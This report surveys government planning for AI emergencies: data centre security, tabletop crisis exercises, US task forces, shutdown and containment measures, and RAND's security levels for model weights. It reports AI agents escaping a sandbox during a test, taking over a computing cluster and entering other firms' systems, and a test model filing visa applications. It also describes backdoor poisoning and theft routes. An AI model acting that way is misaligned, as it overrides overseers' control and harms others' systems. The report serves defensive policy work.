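# Government contingency planning for advanced AI: protecting data centres and negotiating arms-control treaties

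## What are governments preparing for, and why do data centres matter?

Government contingency planning for advanced AI means deciding in advance what a state would do if an AI system caused or threatened a national emergency, including who would act, with what powers and with what equipment. Governments already plan this way for pandemics, floods and nuclear accidents. For AI, it has led to two proposals that go far beyond a crisis plan: that governments help protect the data centres where companies train and run the most capable systems, and that they negotiate treaties limiting how anyone develops such systems. Both proposals are based on the physical facts of how companies make AI.

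### How a model comes out of a data centre

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software gives the model a piece of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the software reinforces whatever worked. Running the trained model means loading the file of weights onto chips and using it to compute answers. Anyone who copies that file has the model without having paid to train it.

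Training and running AI models consists of arithmetic, and compute is the field's word for the processing power that does it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use AI accelerators, chips designed for these calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP (a million billion) every second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, and considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030.

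An AI data centre is one or more neighbouring buildings, under a common owner or operator, full of such chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of these sites, counts buildings within ten kilometres of each other as neighbouring, as a rule of thumb. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a site owned by the company xAI, would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites of mid-2024.

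If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which is plausible for a large training run, Colossus 2 delivers 1.4 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. It could repeat GPT-4's training in about ten hours, while a leading site of mid-2024 would have needed nearly six days. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Belfield imagines for 2030 would take Colossus 2 eleven years, which is why Belfield estimates that it would need tens of millions of chips. Growth on that scale is not obviously unrealistic, since Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

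### The part of AI a state can see

Compute is easier to trace than most other ingredients of AI because it sits in one place and uses a lot of electricity. Research ideas travel in people's heads, and data and code travel over the internet. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which took the figures from Epoch AI's database in May 2026.

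Outsiders can measure such data centres surprisingly well. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then works out the details from further images, building permits and company disclosures. Sometimes its analysts have to infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. When they know the type and number of chips, they instead multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws, which *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) rates as more reliable.

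At many steps of the chip supply chain, Belfield notes, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By contrast, each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that wants to know where accelerators go therefore has only a few sellers to ask.

Data centres matter most for verification, which means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors can check chips more easily than ideas because chips can be counted. Regulators already use compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule applies, as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be.

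Belfield acknowledges that the argument holds only if capability continues to depend on enormous training runs in a few places. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer FLOP, and if developers learn to spread a single run over many distant sites, they will no longer need one conspicuous campus. Finished weights are a bigger exception still, because they fit on ordinary storage drives that satellites cannot detect leaving a building.

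### Four contingencies

Four dangers recur in the planning literature. The easiest to describe is theft of a model, in which an intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weights for a rival. The rival then has the model without paying to train it, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars according to *AI Preparedness*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy, and nobody can take back what the thief has obtained. RAND, an American research institute, grades how hard developers make such theft on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5.

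AI might help someone break into power grids, hospitals or banks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, worries in particular about "offense-dominant" fields, where a new capability helps attackers before anyone can build and install a defence. Saboteurs or missiles could also target the data centres themselves. Disabling a data centre does more damage when more services depend on it, and other services are starting to depend on data centres heavily. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than the country is learning to guard against the risks.

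Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. Until recently, discussion of it was mostly hypothetical. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the sealed system meant to contain them. They got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, Modal Labs and perhaps other firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). IFP adds that several copies of unreleased models worked together and took over an OpenAI computing cluster on the way out, and that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but simpler incidents. None of this meets the strict definition, since OpenAI could still pause its own training afterwards, but it does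 show the first steps towards loss of control happening by accident.

The remaining contingency is an arms race, in which each state builds up because the other does. In AI, a race could end badly if developers neglect safety to stay ahead, or if a government that fears falling behind for good resorts to force. The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is the standard model of this problem. Each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In CFG's "Arms Race" scenario, competition between the United States and China takes priority over safety, and near-miss crises may finally bring the two powers to an uneasy balance.

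The four dangers make one another worse. A theft narrows the leader's margin, which intensifies the race, and developers in a hurry spend less on the monitoring that would catch a system slipping out of control. IFP lists another danger, which it calls speculative, that a company whose internal models are far more capable than any the public can use would gain great economic or political power.

### Why planning became urgent in 2026

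On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by the time Willison (2026) described it on 2 August, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter concerned automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human labour. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed of the riskiest development without stopping AI use in general. The signatories wanted the tools to be built but did not yet ask anyone to use them, a distinction Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

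The letter offers little argument. IFP later identified three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to pace AI development would help. It found empirical support for the first and mainly qualitative arguments for the other two. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget improved it by 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. However, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026.

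METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied the strongest evidence so far that the speed-up is real. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Over 11 weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

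Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. This range matters a good deal to a government planning a programme that takes 18 months to set up. At METR's central figure, models would advance in that time as much as they would have in three years at the earlier pace. The equivalent is 20 months at the low end of the range and more than four years at the high end.

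*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a likely reason why Epoch AI saw no acceleration in August. Public models alone show steady progress apart from one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the acceleration becomes unmistakable only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

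In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

- Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. Say each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms must supply three. The multiple is smaller if algorithms used to contribute more than half, and larger if they contributed less. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
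- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say twelve.

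Every step rests on a simple model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If it is near the truth, AI is already doing more of the research than the doubling in METR's headline suggests. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In a securities filing in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's findings, thinks it already has. On the immediate danger, METR agreed with the company in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low.

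### Fast models, slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they deny that society will change at the same speed. They think the pace of human and organisational change determines the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

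They also doubt that the usual tests measure the right thing, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding of a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it weakens the case for assuming the same doubling on all other tasks. They consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working, the most neglected defence.

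Slow adoption would delay most economic upheaval, but it would do little to delay theft or loss of control, which require only one capable model in one data centre. The models that broke out in July had not been released. Infrastructure is a mixed case because, if Pendleton and colleagues are right, adoption there is outpacing safeguards. That would support the case Kapoor and colleagues make for resilience. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case guarding the weights of the best ones would gain time but little else.

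Some planners try to avoid relying on either view. CFG sketched five futures, from a "Plateau" in which progress slows to a "Takeoff" in which AI systems fully automate their own development, and tested more than forty policies against them. It kept twenty that performed well in all five, including a high-security data centre and verification technology. IFP applied a similar test to its 23 recommendations for the United States, checking whether each would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. It recommends setting common guidelines for protecting model weights, building a data centre where outsiders can verify what happens inside, and using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either side has agreed to any limits.

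## What would a government do in the first days of an AI crisis?

No government has yet faced an AI emergency on the scale that planners fear, so most of the evidence about how one would respond comes from tabletop exercises, simulated crises in which officials play decision-makers and talk through their responses. The case for holding these exercises does not depend on any forecast of AI progress. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst those trends could produce and had to improvise.

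### Three simulated crises

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Each time, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. In the first half of the two-hour session, they learned that a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents sent no messages, and their motives were unknown.

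In another report titled *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises they held with 119 participants. In the scenario, "Viral Uplift", someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The European exercises concerned crime. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competing open-weight model appeared, with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download its weights, so the ministers could no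 longer solve the problem by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

Exercises like these are good at exposing gaps. If experienced officials in several sessions ask for a tool and nobody in the room can say who has it, the tool is probably missing. The exercises cannot show that the tool would work, or how likely the scenario is, because its writers decided what would happen. The results also depend on who plays. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Nine of the twelve players in the third session were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario and give players some of the missing tools, which would be a harder test of whether those tools help.

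### Detecting the problem

The developer will probably be the first to know of a crisis. According to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), detection relies on the tests that developers run before releasing a model and on their monitoring afterwards. Few outsiders check the results. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, and people can modify an open model without being monitored. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best.

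Some laws now require developers to report incidents, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the deadlines. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply with its AI Act, allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

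These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but software can copy itself many times before they pass. If an escaped agent doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day, 256 after two days and 4,096 after three. Real agents might spread much more slowly, or not at all, but a report filed within the legal deadline could still come too late for the easiest remedies.

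The US federal government began to build its own warning system only in October 2026. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes plans for AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. To detect a biological attack, officials might do better to look for the disease than for the misuse of a model. Participants in Viral Uplift ranked biological surveillance and early warning as their greatest need.

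### Deciding that it is an emergency

The European officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. They had no agreed threshold at which a wave of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis. Somani and colleagues found the same gap in AI companies' published safety policies.

China has more written plans for such a crisis. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Seven months later TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. However, Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules deal mainly with harmful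 content and ordinary security failures, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for each dangerous capability a model might develop.

A trigger based on an AI's capabilities can work before anyone is hurt. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed "yellow lines", at which developers add protections and oversight, and "red lines", at which they may have to stop development or release. A government that waited for damage would act later. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, but in Robot Insurgency, 26 people were already dead at the first briefing and the attack had disrupted services across the country.

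A sensitive trigger also produces false alarms. Suppose a country's data centres have 10,000 unusual events a year, one of which is a real loss of control. An alarm that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would go off about a hundred times a year, and each alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real. Officials could sensibly respond to such an alarm by isolating a few machines, but not by switching off a power grid.

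### Working out who did it

The central difficulty in Robot Insurgency was identifying the attacker, because the response depended on who it was. If China had launched the attack, players saw it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which a government could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

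Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is dangerous because officials are under the most pressure to act when they know least about whom to act against.

They asked for a team that could quickly take apart an AI agent, trace its origin or owner, and find out whether the attack was deliberate. Most people with those skills work for AI companies, so the team might have to be run in partnership with them. The owners of the affected networks would also have to share data.

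Some measures, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options, make sense whoever is responsible. The players' list included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four sessions also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US had announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

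### Deciding who is in charge

In the United States, several bodies could claim to lead the response to an AI crisis, and there is no settled chain of command. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed giving the lead to the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also proposed a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office, and contingency plans that would let officials act quickly. In practice the White House runs the response, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes power there as "somewhat informal" and quick to shift.

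On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads its committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads another on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads one on law enforcement.

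The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models themselves. Its recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how Washington should respond (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). The United States is therefore still writing the kind of plan that the RAND players wished they had.

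The task force also began with a real case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton has said that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Both work mainly through investigations and lawsuits, which are slow for the first days of a crisis.

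Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some government review of models, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development. This disagreement could delay the response to an emergency by hours.

The Pentagon has a separate committee for the longer term. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. It must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It must also study what adversaries are building, how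 commanders could override AI systems and how to counter hostile ones. Section 1535 gives it no power to direct a response. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, with a public version, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

### What the government can do to a model

Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. Under it, agencies ask leading developers to let them examine powerful models before release, and the National Security Agency helps identify which models need scrutiny, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. The Commerce Department manages the reviews and has already examined leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports.

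The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the department also used export controls to compel Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, ten days after the order. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

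The withdrawal showed that the US government can take a commercial model off the market without a new law. Withdrawal is much less effective against a model that has escaped or been stolen, because the developer no longer controls every copy.

### Containing the damage

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for this stage, with responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control at three levels of severity. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast for people to supervise, or society becomes too dependent on AI to turn it off. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic interruption that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like a halt in stock trading. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. Officials then need a series of increasingly drastic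 steps, each authorised by senior leaders.

| Severity | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on compute | Network shutdowns, cutting off the system's compute, a coordinated international response |
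| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure that crosses borders | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse |

According to Gruetzemacher, a runaway AI system would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Cutting these off stops the system from spreading, but responders must then remove it before they restore service, or hidden copies could start again.

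Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside and argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That seems optimistic, because officials must know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose a column in the table. The RAND players could not find that out. The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 would also have been hard to classify, since the agents were trying to score well on a test but took over a computing cluster in the process.

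The government would also lack the physical means to respond. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions tried to shut down infected systems, but they did not know which ones were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Some players wanted shutdown switches built into the hardware, because an attacker might disable a software-only switch. Players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

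The most drastic measures could kill people, for example by cutting power to medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest now in backup power and in reserves of food and medicine. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

### Talking to the public and recovering

Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what people should do. Some players favoured a form of civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response depended on. The European officials had an easier case and came to a clearer view. They thought specific, practical advice to the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

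A government also needs a way to deliver the message. One RAND group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so officials would need a separate, secure network to reach companies and allies. International talks also need groundwork laid before a crisis, because in the European sessions they moved too slowly to help during it.

The RAND players wanted clean backup systems to help finance, food and health care recover. Some repair work has begun before any crisis. In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies find and fix software weaknesses (Bordoloi 2026). CNAS also recommends a formal review after each incident to improve the next response.

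### Could emergency powers do harm?

A government that can switch off a model can do so for bad reasons, such as punishing a company it dislikes. The exercises produced only a little evidence on this risk. Two RAND groups, looking back at what the country should have done before the attack, discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products and worried about civil rights and security. Anyone who took control of those switches could cause the disruption the switches were meant to stop.

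The June withdrawal is the closest real precedent, and outsiders have little way to judge it. By November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The refusal does not prove abuse, but without published criteria, the public cannot tell whether a withdrawal was justified, and companies cannot know how to avoid one.

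Officials could also make a bad decision in good faith because their information comes from the developer. In the FlowGPT exercises, ministers had no reliable way to test the model themselves and depended on voluntary, possibly biased assessments from a company their government had funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a public failure.

American policy relies heavily on what companies choose to do. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors and form safety monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors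 have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Securities law would not give a government an independent view of a model on the first night of a crisis, though it may well deter a company from misleading its investors. Kupor and other officials believe that audits and reports to company boards have legal consequences under that law that rival those of ordinary regulation.

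The government can best address both worries by employing its own experts. CNAS recommends that Congress fund CAISI properly and protect whistleblowers, and that agencies prepare mandatory testing and information-sharing rules in case voluntary cooperation fails. Shamir and colleagues add that governments can demand information in return for public funding and contracts. Triggers agreed in advance would also limit misuse, because officials would have to point to a condition that everyone already knew. Emergency orders could also expire after a few days unless a court or legislature renewed them, which would not slow the first response.

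## What would stop a hostile state from stealing or corrupting a model?

An emergency order cannot bring back a stolen model, so governments have to prevent theft before a crisis begins. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people, as Lotz reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026).

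### The ways in

Network intrusion is the most familiar way to steal or corrupt a model. Chinese state-sponsored hackers have entered critical American networks and stayed there undetected for months or even years, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. AI data centres also have a management network, which administrators use to restart and update servers remotely. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation considers this network a particular danger because an intruder who controls it can affect a whole cluster of machines.

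Insiders already have access to a data centre's systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) counts AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators, because the agents act on their own inside the same systems. Supply-chain attackers corrupt a product before it arrives, for example by hiding a weakness in a server, cooling system or piece of software. In December 2022 someone used a malicious software component to attack PyTorch, a framework many developers use to build AI models.

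A spy with physical access can take drives or alter equipment, but sometimes getting close is enough. Working electronics give off faint radio waves and draw varying amounts of power, and these signals can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Outside researchers struggle to check this because chipmakers keep their designs private.

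A rival can also gain some of the benefit of stealing a model without breaking in. It can use distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. American security agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to leading American models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

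### Theft and tampering

A thief can steal a model by copying its weights, which leaves the original unchanged. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report in which RAND (2024) introduced its security levels, shows how much money this can save the thief. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (chunks of text about three-quarters of a word long). A thief with a free copy could have used the $78 million to generate more than 15 trillion tokens. By the time RAND wrote the report, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked and could not be recovered.

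A saboteur changes a model that the developer goes on using. The saboteur might poison the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it receives a certain signal, or alter a checkpoint, a copy the developer saves partway through training so that the run can resume after a fault. Tampering could give a rival influence over every bank, hospital or army that relies on the model, rather than the model's abilities, which it would gain by theft.

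Tampering may also be harder to recognise. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that some defective chips produce wrong results without warning. An operator who discovers a damaged model could therefore have trouble telling whether sabotage or a faulty chip caused the damage.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and estimated which attackers could carry out each of 38 types of attack. It then described the defences a developer would probably need against each class of attacker.

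| Security level | Attacker the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same agencies, but at SL5 they want the model more. An SL5 operation might employ 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, take several years and cost up to $1 billion. The New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion, so a government that wants frontier AI may consider even the most expensive theft cheap by comparison.

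The scale covers only theft, so a developer could rank high on it and still be easy to sabotage. It also grades defences by the attacker they can stop, and attackers have improved since the scale came out in 2024. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI lowers the skill an attack requires. If a criminal gang can now do what only a state could do in 2024, the same defences that met SL4 then may no longer meet it.

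RAND also assumed that developers would keep their best models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate those models. That assumption is weaker for a company close to automating AI research, because such a company may earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

### What SL5 would require

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly with this kind of company in mind. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their standard, a preliminary draft (version 0.1), adds requirements to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls and covers sabotage as well as theft.

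The draft begins with the requirements that take longest to meet, because a company cannot quickly add radio shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a chip already in production. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's leaders expect AI systems to take over AI research by 2028. If they are right, a company that waited until then to order a shielded building and secure chips would lack both during the most dangerous years.

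The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Developers would train models on it and use them there for internal work. The network can include several data centres and offices, as long as they all follow the same rules.

The weights sit deeper inside, in single-site "weight enclaves". Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model, belong in an enclave. Every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run there, and nobody may write and run code on the spot. AI agents can still run unreviewed experiments, but only on confined machines outside the enclave.

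Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in a row, made by different suppliers. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". Suppose each device has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a spy agency can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the agency has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both. The advantage shrinks if both suppliers bought the same faulty part.

The buildings would follow the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with unbroken walls, normally no windows, and no wireless devices. Interlocking doors would stop an intruder from slipping in behind someone else, and at least two authorised people would always have to be present. The racks that process the weights would have their own shielding, which would weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

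The accelerators would have to keep the weights secret even from the host server, encrypt everything they send one another and run only signed code. Existing chips do not meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers do not usually promise that a chip will withstand a physical attack. Buyers therefore have to demand these protections while the next generation is still being designed.

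Staff may be the weakest part of the plan. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five grades of sensitivity and prescribe deeper background checks for each higher grade, but they concede that private vetting has inherent limits. A company cannot search the records a government uses for a security clearance. Belfield likewise expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of the scale.

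### Making theft slow

The draft's most distinctive defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an intruder might get in unnoticed, and try to ensure that copying the weights would still take too long. This works because a leading model's weights are so large that nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason.

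To steal a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, a thief has to move a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits.

- At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

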